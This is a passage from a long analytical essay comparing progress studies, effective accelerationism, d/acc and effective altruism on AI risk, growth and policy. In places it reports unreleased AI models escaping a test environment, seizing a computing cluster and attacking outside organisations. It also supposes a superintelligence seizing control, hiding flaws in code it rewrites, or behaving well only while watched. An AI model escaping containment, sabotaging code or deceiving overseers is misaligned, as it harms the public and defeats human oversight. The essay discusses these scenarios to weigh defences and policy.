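It is best to prefer technologies that are useful even if the forecast is wrong. Cleaner air and sounder software would clearly be useful either way. IFP also wants to track what AI can do in each field, so that people know which defence to build next. One example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program is correct. Doing this for all critical infrastructure would have been extremely expensive in 2025, but AI might soon make it cheap, so it may be better to prepare for that than to pay for the work early.

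### Defending against the AI itself

Most of these projects protect people from other people who misuse AI, but Buterin argues that such defences would also help against a misaligned superintelligence. It might try to take over by hacking the world's computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. Cyber, biological and information defences would make each of these harder.

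A recent incident supports him, at least for today's systems. In August 2026, IFP described how unreleased OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July, taken over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations. The models escaped through weaknesses in computer security, so better security could have stopped them.

The argument is less convincing for a superintelligence, which might find a method that isn't on Buterin's list. It might not need to attack if people had already put it in charge of their companies and armies. Defenders also increasingly depend on AI. A misaligned model that rewrote 100 million lines of code would have a good opportunity to hide flaws in them, and human reviewers might miss the subtle ones. Work on sleeper agents addresses this risk directly, but it is alignment research more than defence.

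For the long term, Buterin proposes avoiding independent superintelligent agents. He wants people to develop AI as a tool for now and later connect it closely to human brains, so that any superintelligence is partly human. This would require technology that doesn't exist yet, and companies are already selling agents.

### Buying time

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that defences will take too long. If powerful AI is only a few years away, his critics said, speeding up good technologies isn't enough, and somebody has to slow down the bad ones. The objection has become more pressing since. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that some people thought AI could be training its own more powerful successors by the following summer.

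IFP's estimates leave little time to build defences. In August 2026, it estimated that by the end of the year Chinese organisations would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. That left about four months to prepare. It also estimated that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months, so they would double twelve times during a five-year project like the Great Refactor. AI can also speed up the defenders' programming, but it can do less about slow government purchasing or a shortage of factories.

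Buterin now supports two ways of slowing AI development if necessary. The first is legal liability for the harm AI does. He would start with users, because they decide what to do with a system, and add the companies that develop or offer it, because users may be unable to pay. He also suggests making people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, to give them a strong reason to secure it.

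If liability isn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep working. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. The proposal is odd for an advocate of decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin calls both liability and the computing cut temporary stopgaps, since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

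IFP's August report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, reached a more cautious version of the same conclusion. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the government to develop ways to "pace" AI that does AI research. IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies slowing this research yet, but it proposes agreeing in advance on thresholds for severe risk. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power from the risky research to safety work, public defences or new uses for existing AI.

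To prepare, IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. It also wants tools for checking how other companies and countries use their AI chips, a problem that barely 50 people worldwide are working on. These measures would be useful even if the risk proved small. But a threshold helps only if people notice in time that somebody has crossed it, and IFP itself says that automated research could speed up AI with little warning.

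IFP also hopes to buy time by keeping the United States ahead of China. In October it argued that the government could use its existing powers to double the American lead by the end of 2027. Buterin dislikes this approach because it assumes that one's own side can be trusted, and because it might combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. He would rather limit everyone equally. Even if IFP's plan worked, the lead might still be too short. In August IFP estimated it at about eight months, so doubling it would give sixteen months, but the Great Refactor needs three to five years.

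## How progress studies differs from effective accelerationism

Supporters of progress studies and effective accelerationism (e/acc) both want faster technology and a richer civilisation, and both complain about regulators, so outsiders can easily mistake one movement for the other. But the founders of e/acc argue from physics, and their enthusiasm for AI comes with far fewer reservations.

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in 2022, under pseudonyms. "Beff Jezos" was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded Extropic, which builds a new kind of AI hardware. Bayeslord, who co-founded the movement with him, still uses a pseudonym. Verdon gave his fullest account of the movement in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023. He was reacting to the gloom of late 2021 and early 2022, which he thought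 would help bring about the bad future people expected, and he wanted optimism to spread just as easily.

Forbes had just identified him, partly by comparing recordings of his voice. Around the same time, OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a hostile account of both e/acc and effective altruism, says the phrase entered the mainstream during that fight.

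### An argument from physics

Verdon and his co-founders set out their doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They begin with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how life emerged. Matter that takes in energy from its surroundings can settle into arrangements that are good at capturing more energy and giving it off as heat. A living thing does this much better than a rock of the same mass, and also copies itself. Intelligence helps it find more energy. The founders conclude that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should follow this "will of the universe".

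They appeal to a result about entropy, which rises when useful energy turns into waste heat. In suitable units, and leaving out some technical conditions,

chance of a process ÷ chance of its exact reverse = e^(entropy produced)

A process that produces 10 units of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. But the equation compares a process only with its own reverse, so it can't be used to rank two different futures, such as one where people build superintelligence in 2028 and one where they build it in 2040. Which of those happens also depends on what people decide to do.

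Even if physics did favour one future, that wouldn't make it good. A commenter on the founders' notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that doesn't justify letting the woman die.

The founders' second argument, about competition, is better. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which in its simplest form is

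yearly rise in average fitness = variance in fitness

Suppose half of an economy consists of firms that grow at 10 percent a year and half of firms that don't grow at all. The average growth rate is 5 percent, and it rises by about a quarter of a percentage point a year as the growing firms become a larger share of the economy. If every firm grew at 5 percent, the average would never improve. The founders therefore want as much variety as possible in companies, technologies and even governments. They think regulators reduce variety because a regulator can only manage a system simple enough to understand.

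This is close to the progress movement's own case for letting many people try things. That case depends on failed experiments hurting mainly the people who run them. When a bad restaurant closes, for example, the rest of the town can eat elsewhere. Trying more kinds of experiments is much less attractive if one of them could kill everybody.

### Many AIs instead of one

Verdon argues that a world with many competing AI systems is safer than one with a few. He takes the idea from quantum computing, where engineers spread information over many components so that damage to one doesn't destroy it. He argues that people can be corrupted or bought, so a system that a few people control can fail all at once. He wants open-source AI to stay close behind the leading companies, and told Fridman that he doesn't expect any company to leap far ahead of the others. He also worries that the supply of chips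 depends on a handful of firms. He has a commercial interest in that part of the argument, because his chip company, Extropic, would benefit if customers wanted alternatives.

Verdon expects markets to make individual AI systems safe. He argues that whoever deploys a system should be liable for what it does, so customers will avoid unreliable systems and pay outside auditors to identify the good ones. Fridman raised the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's worry that natural selection will favour AI systems over people. Verdon replied that people do the selecting by continuing to run the systems that are useful to them, much as their ancestors turned wolves into dogs.

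That account is reasonable for AI systems that people can inspect, compare and switch off. It applies less well to a system that behaves well only while its customers are watching, because the market would reward that system too. The account also assumes that the harm comes after deployment. The OpenAI models that attacked outside organisations in July 2026 were unreleased, so no customer could reject them.

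Whether more developers make the world safer depends on how often they can contain each other's failures. Suppose each developer has an independent 1 percent chance a year of losing control of a system that could cause a catastrophe. With three developers, the chance that at least one loses control is about 3 percent a year. With fifty, it is almost 40 percent. If three developers could never contain such a system, fifty would be safer only if they contained at least 94 percent of the failures. Verdon offers no evidence about how many they would contain, and no one has a good way to measure this for systems that don't exist yet.

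Verdon does believe in one existential risk, which is that a few companies and the government will control AI together and use it to rule everyone else. He therefore wants a "separation of AI and state". He considers this risk far more likely than a machine rebellion, because history has many tyrants and no machine rebellions.

Verdon declines to give a p(doom) because he thinks society is too chaotic for anyone to calculate one and evolution has made people dwell on frightening futures. Cowen makes similar points. But Verdon can't use chaos to dismiss an AI catastrophe and then rank tyranny as more likely. If history is good enough evidence for his rough judgement about tyranny, other people can make rough judgements about AI.

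### Andreessen's manifesto

The most famous statement of these attitudes came from outside the founding group, in Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023. As 404 Media reported, Andreessen lists "existential risk" and "Precautionary Principle" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He also describes preventing AI from saving lives as "a form of murder". He doesn't estimate existential risk or explain why it is small. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he had a powerful argument about the harm of slowing down, but spoiled it by adding a list of enemies.

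Andreessen defended the line about murder in an interview with James Pethokoukis, a conservative writer on progress. He said people notice the harm a new technology does but not the patients who die because a cure came late, and that those deaths matter just as much. He is right that delay can kill. But by the same principle, the people a future AI disaster would kill should also count, even though nobody can see them yet.

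### Where the movements part

Crawford responded to e/acc soon after the fight at OpenAI, in *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*. He understood the backlash against effective altruism, whose constant talk of extinction he found exhausting. He loved the boldness of e/acc but saw little in it beyond "memes and vibes". He argued that people who want an abundant future also need answers to hard questions about risk and governance.

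The founders' notes contain a theory, though a poor one, so "memes and vibes" is an unfair description of them. Crawford's essay doesn't discuss the theory's physics. The theory matters because it gives e/acc a different idea of what progress is for.

Crawford values progress because of what it does for people. In his exchange with Collier, he calls himself neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He wants to live in a world of progress and enjoy it, and wants the same for everyone he cares about. He thinks people share values such as life, health and happiness because of their nature as living things. The founders of e/acc, by contrast, profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. They call it anthropocentric to insist on keeping the human form.

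If machines replaced humanity and filled the galaxy with thriving, conscious minds, Crawford would consider it a catastrophe, since everyone he wanted to benefit would be dead. By the standard in the founders' notes, it could be a great success. The founders care whether the machines are conscious, but they say there is no need to worry because unconscious ones would lose out in evolution. They give no evidence for this. Verdon sounded more moderate on the podcast, where he predicted that people would merge with AI and spoke of a responsibility to future humans. Plenty of people who put "e/acc" in their profiles may have just wanted better technology.

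The movements also differ on whether progress needs protection. Crawford considers it fragile because most inventive periods in history were short, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. Verdon thinks physics makes a better future statistically likely, but he also says that people have to believe in it and build it, and that civilisation must "grow or die". These claims are consistent only if people can disrupt the tendency that physics creates. In that case, a reckless AI project could disrupt it, just as a regulator could.

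In a December 2022 newsletter quoted by the Daily Maverick, Bayeslord wrote that humanity should "grow out of" its problems. Crawford agrees that growth solves problems, but his solutionism also calls for deliberate work on the dangers that growth creates.

Many people in the progress movement want the government to do more in some areas. Crawford mentions public investment in science and technology, modeled on Operation Warp Speed, though the movement's libertarians are less keen. Verdon mostly wants the government to stay out of AI.

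The two movements also argue differently. Supporters of e/acc call their opponents "doomers" and "decels", while Crawford asks for deep research and honest consideration of counterarguments. After his own essay appeared, he added notes conceding that he might have misread events at OpenAI and that a quotation he had used might misrepresent the investor Jaan Tallinn.

### Shared friends

The boundary is much less clear among people who read and write about progress. Pethokoukis, for example, belongs to both camps. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he said he had not yet found a word in Andreessen's manifesto that he disagreed with, and thought it was obvious that slowing AI leads to deaths. Andreessen had endorsed Pethokoukis's book *The Conservative Futurist*. Both also accept the stagnation thesis. Andreessen blames regulators and hostile elites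 for stagnation, and points out that television screens keep getting cheaper while housing, education and health care get more expensive.

The groups also have a financial connection. Crawford counts American dynamism as part of the progress coalition, and Andreessen's firm invests in companies under that label. Such investments are weaker evidence of a common cause than donations to the same organisations would be.

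Others close to the progress movement disliked the manifesto. Buterin wrote d/acc in response. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published counterarguments, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The usual labels for the AI debate don't help to distinguish the two groups. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center invited Crawford to a November 2025 panel that divided the debate into accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics (*AI Triad*). Crawford shares the accelerationists' hopes for growth and some of the safetyists' fears.

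### More than a difference of tone?

Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses e/acc as a rebranding of free-market optimism for the age of AI. A critic could say the same of progress studies, and argue that it differs from e/acc only in its more polite tone. Comparing the policies each group supports is a good test of this, because groups that differ only in tone should support the same policies. The comparison should include the think tank IFP, which does more policy work than Crawford.

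| Question | Verdon | Crawford | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should test AI models? | Private auditors, because customers will want them | Developers, before and after release, with help from outside testers | A better-funded government testing body, among others |
| Should the state control who builds AI? | No, because it would create a cartel | No licences for chips or training runs, and no agency to approve models | It proposes thresholds for severe risk, with incentives to change course |
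| How much safety work should companies do? | As much as the market rewards | Enough to plan protections for more capable models | More than the market rewards, with public money for defences |
| Should AI development ever slow down? | No | He doesn't object to a narrow or temporary halt | Not yet, but the government should prepare |

The critic is right about licensing. Crawford's tone is gentler, but he would oppose licensing large training runs, as Verdon would. Their reasons also overlap, since both fear that rules meant for safety would give the government too much power.

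The other rows show real differences. When Fridman asked whether companies should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, Verdon called the figure arbitrary and said companies would spend whatever they needed to compete. His answer leaves out dangers to people outside the company, which IFP wants public money to address. Verdon accepts that whoever deploys a system should be liable, though Buterin would go further on both liability and computing power.

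The groups would also respond differently to evidence that AI is dangerous. If tests showed that new models reliably sought power, Crawford would have to move AI to a more dangerous level on his scale, and IFP's thresholds might take effect. Verdon could accept the same results and still hold that more competition was the remedy, because his theory specifies no result that would justify slowing down.

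### What became of e/acc

By late 2026 the e/acc label had lost much of its appeal. It made people stand out when few thought AI would transform the world, but became less distinctive as that belief spread. Verdon still argues for e/acc. In April 2026 Andreessen's firm published *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a debate between him and Buterin about whether anyone can or should steer AI. Later that year the physicist Hsu interviewed him in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* about the same physics and the same fear of centralised power.

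Some attitudes associated with effective accelerationism are still common even where the label is no longer used. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) complains that people far beyond the fringe now treat building superintelligence as fast as possible as a moral duty, and that SpaceX used the prospect of such AI to sell its shares. She is a critic of the whole industry, and many of the people she describes have probably never read effective accelerationism's arguments about entropy, since investors can want fast AI for ordinary reasons such as profit.

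The quarrel with effective altruism has also reached the government. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that on 16 September 2026, an account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with the caption that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Verdon's own theory gives him reason to be wary of such allies, since he most fears a future where the government and a few companies control AI together.

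## Effective altruism's case for putting existential risk first

Many effective altruists admire technology about as much as Crawford does and agree with him that the last two centuries of growth were very good for people, although supporters of e/acc tend to treat them as enemies of technology. They disagree with progress studies about what to do next, because they think an extra dollar or researcher does more good by reducing existential risk than by speeding up growth.

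Some of the leading figures also share the premise that the distant future matters a great deal. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a philosophy paper from Oxford, lists Cowen among the recent proponents of longtermism, along with Bostrom and Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is about existential risk. Max Daniel (2021), in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, thought the two movements were probably closer to each other than either was to any other popular worldview. Members of both think the Industrial Revolution is underrated. Effective altruists would also count the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb as turning points, because they first made humanity able to destroy itself.

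### Why growth can wait

The argument for putting existential risk first begins with the claim that growth can't go on forever. In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) expects material progress to level off long before human society ends. After that, people would live equally well whether their ancestors' economies had grown quickly or slowly. He therefore resists the common argument that adding to progress now must be very valuable because past progress made life much better. Slow growth would only delay the plateau, while extinction would prevent civilisation from ever reaching it.

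Suppose a year of life today is worth *v*, a year on the plateau is worth *V*, and civilisation will end on a fixed date. Bringing all progress forward by one year replaces a year at today's level with an extra year on the plateau, so

value of a one-year head start = *V* − *v*

If *V* is 100 times *v*, the head start is worth 99 years at today's level. If the plateau would last a million years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10,000 years on the plateau, or a million years at today's level. That is about 10,000 times as much as the head start.

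Crawford objected that he cared about raising the growth rate, which does more than give people a few years' head start. Daniel answered that this depends on how long civilisation lasts. Over 500 years, an economy growing at 3 percent ends up over 100 times as rich as one growing at 2 percent. Over much longer periods, neither rate is possible. Growth of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would multiply the world economy by about 10^86. There are only about 10^70 atoms within a million light years, so each atom would have to support 10^16 economies the size of today's.

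Crawford didn't trust anyone to extrapolate that far. He suggested that economic value might eventually depend more on how people arrange matter than on how much of it they have, and asked for an "epistemic discount" on claims about the far future. Daniel admitted he wasn't certain, but said that if he was so wrong about physics, he would have no idea what to do and no particular reason to favour growth. This is a good reply to the hope of endless growth, but a weaker one to Crawford's general distrust of very long forecasts, which also applies to the million-year plateau.

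Ord raises a different problem. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), calls himself a natural optimist and an advocate for progress, but thinks the usual case for it has a gap. The head start is worth *V* − *v* only if the end comes on a fixed date, as it would if the sun burned out. If people eventually invent something that destroys them, bringing all progress forward by a year also brings the end forward by a year. They then lose a year at today's level and gain nothing. If *q* is the probability that the date is fixed,

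expected value of a one-year head start = *qV* − *v*

This is positive when *q* is greater than *v*/*V*. If the final years are 10 times as good as the present ones, a 10 percent chance of a fixed date is enough to break even. Ord considers this a promising way to defend the case for progress, and he doesn't claim that faster progress is bad. He objects that historians can show that progress has improved life so far without showing whether it brings humanity's end closer. He also accepts that progress may be better than stagnation, and so worth protecting, even if speeding it up is a mistake.

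### Crawford's question

In June 2021 Crawford posted *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* on the EA Forum ("XR" stands for existential risk). He pictured humanity in a car on a highway. Both groups want to go forward, and would like to go faster as long as the car doesn't crash. Effective altruists think the driver needs a better grip on the wheel before accelerating. The progress movement thinks the car is already slowing down, and that this is the more urgent problem.

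Crawford suspected that effective altruists would accept any sacrifice for even the smallest reduction in existential risk. He compared this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. He wrote that if faster progress could end poverty a century sooner, failing to speed it up would itself be something like a global catastrophe.

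Several respondents said there were limits to what they would give up to reduce existential risk, and denied that the chances of reducing it were tiny. An AI alignment researcher guessed that the field could cut the risk by about three percentage points. Estimates of the danger itself aren't tiny either. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers' median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

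Crawford replied that a project to reduce existential risk should be judged by how much it reduces the danger and what it costs, not by the size of the danger. He was right, but projects to promote progress should be judged the same way. One scientist or one campaigner for better research funding will probably change nothing, so the case for their work also depends on multiplying a small chance by a large benefit.

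The best answer was about how neglected each cause is. The world spends about 2 percent of its output on research and development. Ord had suggested spending 0.1 percent on existential risk, roughly what people spend on ice cream and about 1,000 times what the world was spending on existential risk at the time. Research and development was therefore getting about 20,000 times as much money as existential risk. The first few million dollars spent on a problem usually buy the easiest improvements, so money should go further on the more neglected cause. The respondent who gave these figures thought faster technological progress was probably good on balance, but not the top priority.

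This comparison is a little unfair to progress studies, which mostly tries to make existing research work better. Few people work on that either. If research is worth at least what it costs, a reform that made all of it 1 percent more productive would be worth at least 0.02 percent of world output a year, or 200 times what the world was then spending on existential risk. Effective altruists therefore also have to show that such reforms are harder to achieve than reductions in risk. However, companies and governments already have some reason to improve research, since they get part of the benefit.

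The figures are also out of date. They imply that the world was spending about $100 million a year on existential risk, and in August 2026 IFP wanted at least $84 million a year for a single American testing body. But there are still reasons to expect the world to spend too little. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury in May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, argued that modern economies may be better at creating dangerous capabilities than at building safeguards. Most of the benefit of a safeguard goes to other countries and later generations, so no government has enough reason to pay for it.

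By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than Crawford had expected. He had thought many effective altruists considered progress studies harmful. Most of those who answered thought it was fine but less important than their own work, though some wanted to delay particular technologies, such as those that would make biological weapons easier to build. Crawford was glad that people were working on existential risk, but couldn't see it as the only thing worth funding. Peter Hartree, commenting on Daniel's post, said that even Cowen agreed the world should spend more on it, but Hartree thought Cowen still wanted most people to work on growth.

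### If only living people count

One respondent to Crawford thought the case for progress studies was strongest if one cares mainly about people alive today, especially in rich countries. But he thought even those people would benefit more from work on AI and engineered pandemics than from progress studies.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, another post on the EA Forum, accepts Bostrom's reasoning for an asteroid, which could leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but not for AI. It argues that an AI system that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of its own. The loss to weigh against the lives AI could save through faster medical progress would then be the eight billion people alive today.

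The arithmetic is quite different on this view. If advanced AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, then each year of delay means 60 million more deaths, and each percentage point of extinction risk avoided saves 80 million lives on average. Cutting the risk by one point therefore justifies a delay of at most 16 months, compared with the 10 million years that Bostrom's argument allows. The post reaches a similar conclusion, accepting a one-year delay that cuts the risk by ten points but rejecting a ten-year delay that cuts it by one.

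Many people will not accept that a galaxy full of machines makes up for the loss of humanity's future. Crawford wouldn't accept it either, although he puts more weight on actual people than on possible ones. The objection is also much stronger against delaying AI than against funding safety research, since the research may not delay AI. Most of the effective altruists who answered Crawford mainly wanted more safety research.

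### Rowing and steering

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and later ran Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder. Five months after Crawford's question, his Cold Takes post *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* compared the world to a ship. "Rowing" means advancing science, technology and growth to reach the ship's current destination sooner. "Steering" means anticipating where the world is heading and trying to reach somewhere better. Karnofsky names Collison, Cowen and Andreessen as rowers and says that longtermists are unusually committed to steering.

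Karnofsky is surprisingly generous to the rowers. He says that if he had lived two thousand years ago, it wouldn't have been obvious to him that more wealth and technology would improve life. But rowing has made life better for most people over the last couple of centuries, even if nobody fully understands why. Steering has a much worse record. Communists had a detailed vision of the long-run future, and the results were very bad. Karnofsky also says that longtermists have looked for cases where people foresaw a particular development more than 10 or 20 years away and successfully acted on it, and haven't found many.

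He favours steering anyway because he thinks the most important events ahead are easier to foresee than they used to be. The ship has been on the open sea, with little to steer around, and is now approaching visible obstacles. He also thinks that today's forecasters are more careful than earlier ones and that too few people try to steer.

Karnofsky was right to single out advanced AI in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. That supports his claim about foresight, but it doesn't show that anyone can steer. People can foresee a danger and still respond to it in the wrong way, as Bostrom nearly did when he recommended building superintelligence before nanotechnology. Karnofsky himself wants longtermists to think harder about the limits of steering.

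### Collier and Crawford

The dialogue that Collier and Crawford published in Asterisk in June 2024 goes further into why the two movements think differently. Crawford traced effective altruism to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that people should give away much of what they have to help the very poor. Others then extended this concern to everyone who might ever live, and so to extinction. Crawford called this a top-down way of thinking and said that people in the progress movement mostly started by looking at history.

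Collier, who edits Asterisk, thought this history was too simple. Between about 2007 and 2009, philosophers in Oxford were encouraging people to give to the global poor, Karnofsky and a colleague were starting GiveWell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would cause human extinction. These groups later worked together but never completely merged. Collier isn't a longtermist. She worries about AI because it could change the world within a few decades, and that worry doesn't require any views about the next million years.

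Crawford and Collier disagreed most clearly about quantitative models. Crawford said that effective altruists will trust a calculation even when it contradicts their intuition, whereas progress people would rather find and fund brilliant people with crazy ideas. Collier agreed that spreadsheets leave things out, and she often warns other effective altruists not to rely on them. But she finds it useful to build a model even when she throws away the result, because building it forces her to check her assumptions.

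Collier also criticised p(doom), partly because a precise figure can make a guess look rigorous, but she rejected Crawford's appeal to Knightian uncertainty. If nobody can say anything about the risk, nobody can say whether we are heading for runaway change or centuries of business as usual. Collier thought people could say more than that by looking at existing AI systems and asking how they might develop. Her argument is stronger, because Crawford makes such judgements himself, for instance when he says AI probably won't seek power.

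Crawford also thought that effective altruists treat progress as almost unstoppable, while his own movement considers it fragile. Collier replied that this leaves out differential technology development, which many effective altruists favour. Each view of progress may be right about different technologies. AI has advanced quickly without much help from progress studies, while housing and nuclear power in the United States have suffered from the kind of obstruction Crawford fears.

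Crawford defended a kind of enlightened self-interest. He said you would be a monster not to save a child drowning in front of you, but he denied Singer's claim that you have the same duty to a poor child far away. Collier is an altruist and more or less a utilitarian. She compares any other use of money with giving it to GiveWell's best charities, which can save a life for about $3,000. She expects progress to make future lives far better, but notes that funding it instead of those charities means less help for some of the poorest people alive.

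Finally, Crawford called effective altruism technocratic, meaning that its members want educated experts to run things. He prefers to let many people try things and see what works. He complained that effective altruists think about policy but rarely about public opinion, and call a conflict a "coordination" problem when some people simply hate the technology. His example was the crowd that set fire to a Waymo car in San Francisco. Collier answered that effective altruists disagree too much among themselves to have a single political programme. She said she had no ideological commitment for or against any particular measure, and that aviation had benefited from competent regulators.

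Collier conceded that warnings can be too effective. She thinks the fear of nuclear power in the 1970s grew out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons and led to a terrible policy mistake. But she also questioned the progress movement's nostalgia for the 1950s. Electrification, cars, plastics and radio mostly came from the half-century before, when people were often frightened by how fast life was changing. She suspects the confidence of the 1950s came more from stability than from rapid progress.

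### Shared people and money

The two movements have always shared members and projects. Asterisk comes out of effective altruism but also publishes essays on the causes of growth. The Progress Forum, where Crawford's community talks, runs on software from the rationalist forum LessWrong. In *All of Trey Causey's Comments + Replies*, a reader asks Crawford whether this association is too close. Crawford answers that the progress community has its own identity, and that he became interested in progress before he knew anything about effective altruism.

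Effective altruist money also supports growth. According to *Economic policy in poor countries*, a post on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy had made roughly 300 grants since 2015, worth almost $200 million, in areas that included land use, immigration and scientific research. The post cites Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, who argued that much of its American policy work probably does at least as much good per dollar as giving cash to very poor people, but that relatively little of it matches GiveWell's top charities, which do about ten times as much good as cash. An attempt to change planning law in California, for example, will probably fail, but success would bring such a large economic gain that the attempt may still be worth funding. Open Philanthropy also hired Matt Clancy, whose newsletter was one of the movement's early offshoots, to run its innovation policy work. The organization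 now calls itself Coefficient Giving and has a fund for abundance and growth.

Some effective altruists have argued that their movement should do much more to promote economic growth in poor countries. Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead criticised its preference for small aid programmes that researchers can test in randomised trials. They thought that about four person-years of research would find ways to promote growth that do more good than GiveWell's top charities. This goal differs from speeding up progress at the technological frontier, and progress studies has tended to neglect it.

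Whitaker (2021), in *The crux*, suggested that effective altruists should concentrate on things that only they would do, such as AI alignment, because plenty of other people will work on global health. In an earlier part of the same series, *The Crux*, he warned against turning the disagreement into a grand clash between people who drive history forward and people who try to stop it.

By 2026 that division had partly broken down, because people outside effective altruism were doing the work too. For example, IFP's proposals on risk thresholds and government testing are close to what many effective altruists want. The politics have become more hostile, as the Department of War's post in September showed. Crawford's 2024 advice that effective altruists pay more attention to politics looks better now than it did then.

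### What evidence could change

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can learn more about, such as how likely AI systems are to escape control and whether safety work reduces that risk. In 2021 Crawford thought it was much clearer how to raise growth by a percentage point or two than how to prevent an AI catastrophe, since economists have a long historical record to learn from. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied on Daniel's post that safety researchers can test an idea on a real AI system within hours or weeks, whereas nobody can run an experiment on the whole world economy. His argument is stronger now that AI systems have broken out of test environments, because researchers can study these real failures. But a method that works on these systems may still fail on a superintelligence.

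It will be much harder to settle whether general progress is good on balance. One person who answered Crawford's question illustrated this with a toy model in which the quality *Q* of the world's projects follows a bell curve. A good project is worth *Q*^3 and a bad one *Q*^7, which is negative. Bad projects get the larger exponent because it may be easier to wreck the world than to improve it. Progress does slightly more harm than good if the average project is 0.6 standard deviations better than neutral, but slightly more good than harm if it is 0.7 better. The exponents are invented, but nobody could measure the real average precisely enough to distinguish the two cases.

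Other differences are about values, and no experiment will settle them. Collier feels an obligation to strangers that Crawford doesn't share, and longtermists put more weight than he does on people who don't exist yet. Crawford said that he might favour speed less if people had already conquered ageing. He would then have less to gain from hurrying and much more to lose in a catastrophe. In *Patrick Collison on Effective Altruism*, Crawford asked Collison to compare the two movements. Collison called effective altruism a "totalizing framework", though he didn't mean this as an insult, and questioned whether it would be good for everyone to think that way.

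Temperament accounts for some of the remaining difference between the two movements. Hartree guessed that more leading figures in progress studies than in effective altruism have ridden a motorbike. He also quoted an interview in which Cowen said people can choose to be builders or "nervous Nellies" and recommended being a builder. Crawford doubts that argument can change such differences much. But motorcyclists mostly risk their own lives, and people who enjoy that still need a reason to take risks on behalf of everyone else.

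## What the movement's publications, fellowships and grants do about AI

The progress movement has no official position on AI, and the essays of Cowen and Crawford show only what two prominent members think. Its magazines, fellowships and conferences give a better idea of what interests the rest of the movement. Since 2024, the people who run them have mostly treated AI as a useful technology that slow institutions struggle to adopt. They have paid less attention to safety, though the main conference added it to its programme in 2026.

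### Magazines

Demand for human radiologists has never been higher, although their job seemed ideal for AI to take over. Deena Mousa examined the job in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Stripe's magazine Works in Progress. Radiology involves digital images, repeatable tasks and clear measures of success. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists and can classify a scan in under a second.

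Both can be true because detecting pneumonia is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and somebody still has to take responsibility for mistakes. Faster work can also increase demand. If AI halved the time a radiologist spends on each scan, and doctors responded by ordering two and a half times as many scans, radiologists would have 25 percent more work. The radiology case is useful evidence about jobs and fits Cowen's view that AI will spread slowly, but it has little bearing on catastrophic risk.

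After the movement's 2025 conference, its media partner, the online magazine Big Think, published a special issue called *The Engine of Progress*. The Roots of Progress Institute's *AI Protopia* quotes two essays on AI from the issue. In one, the writer Anton Leicht compares AI to a spacecraft leaving the solar system, because it has developed quickly among San Francisco's technology companies and now has to get through much slower political and legal institutions. Leicht thinks people will need to build shortcuts through these institutions and also recognise when a shortcut is a mistake. Leicht sees this balance as what distinguishes the progress movement from accelerationism.

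In the other essay, the policy analyst Dean Ball asks who should pay when a new technology does harm. Early trains often hit cattle that had wandered onto the tracks. Most earlier precedents would have required the railway companies to fence their lines, but courts in the northern United States decided that the country needed railways quickly and made the neighbouring landowners build the fences instead. They also made passengers responsible for protecting their luggage from ordinary jolts. Ball asks whether judges could balance innovation and accountability for AI in a similar way.

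The railway cases are a good example of law adapting to a technology without a new regulator. But the courts were in effect making farmers subsidise the railways. That was tolerable because farmers could build fences, and those who didn't could lose only a limited number of cows. Some precautions against AI are similar, since a company can secure its own computers. But nobody can protect themselves in this way from an engineered pandemic, so there is a much stronger case for making developers pay for precautions against that.

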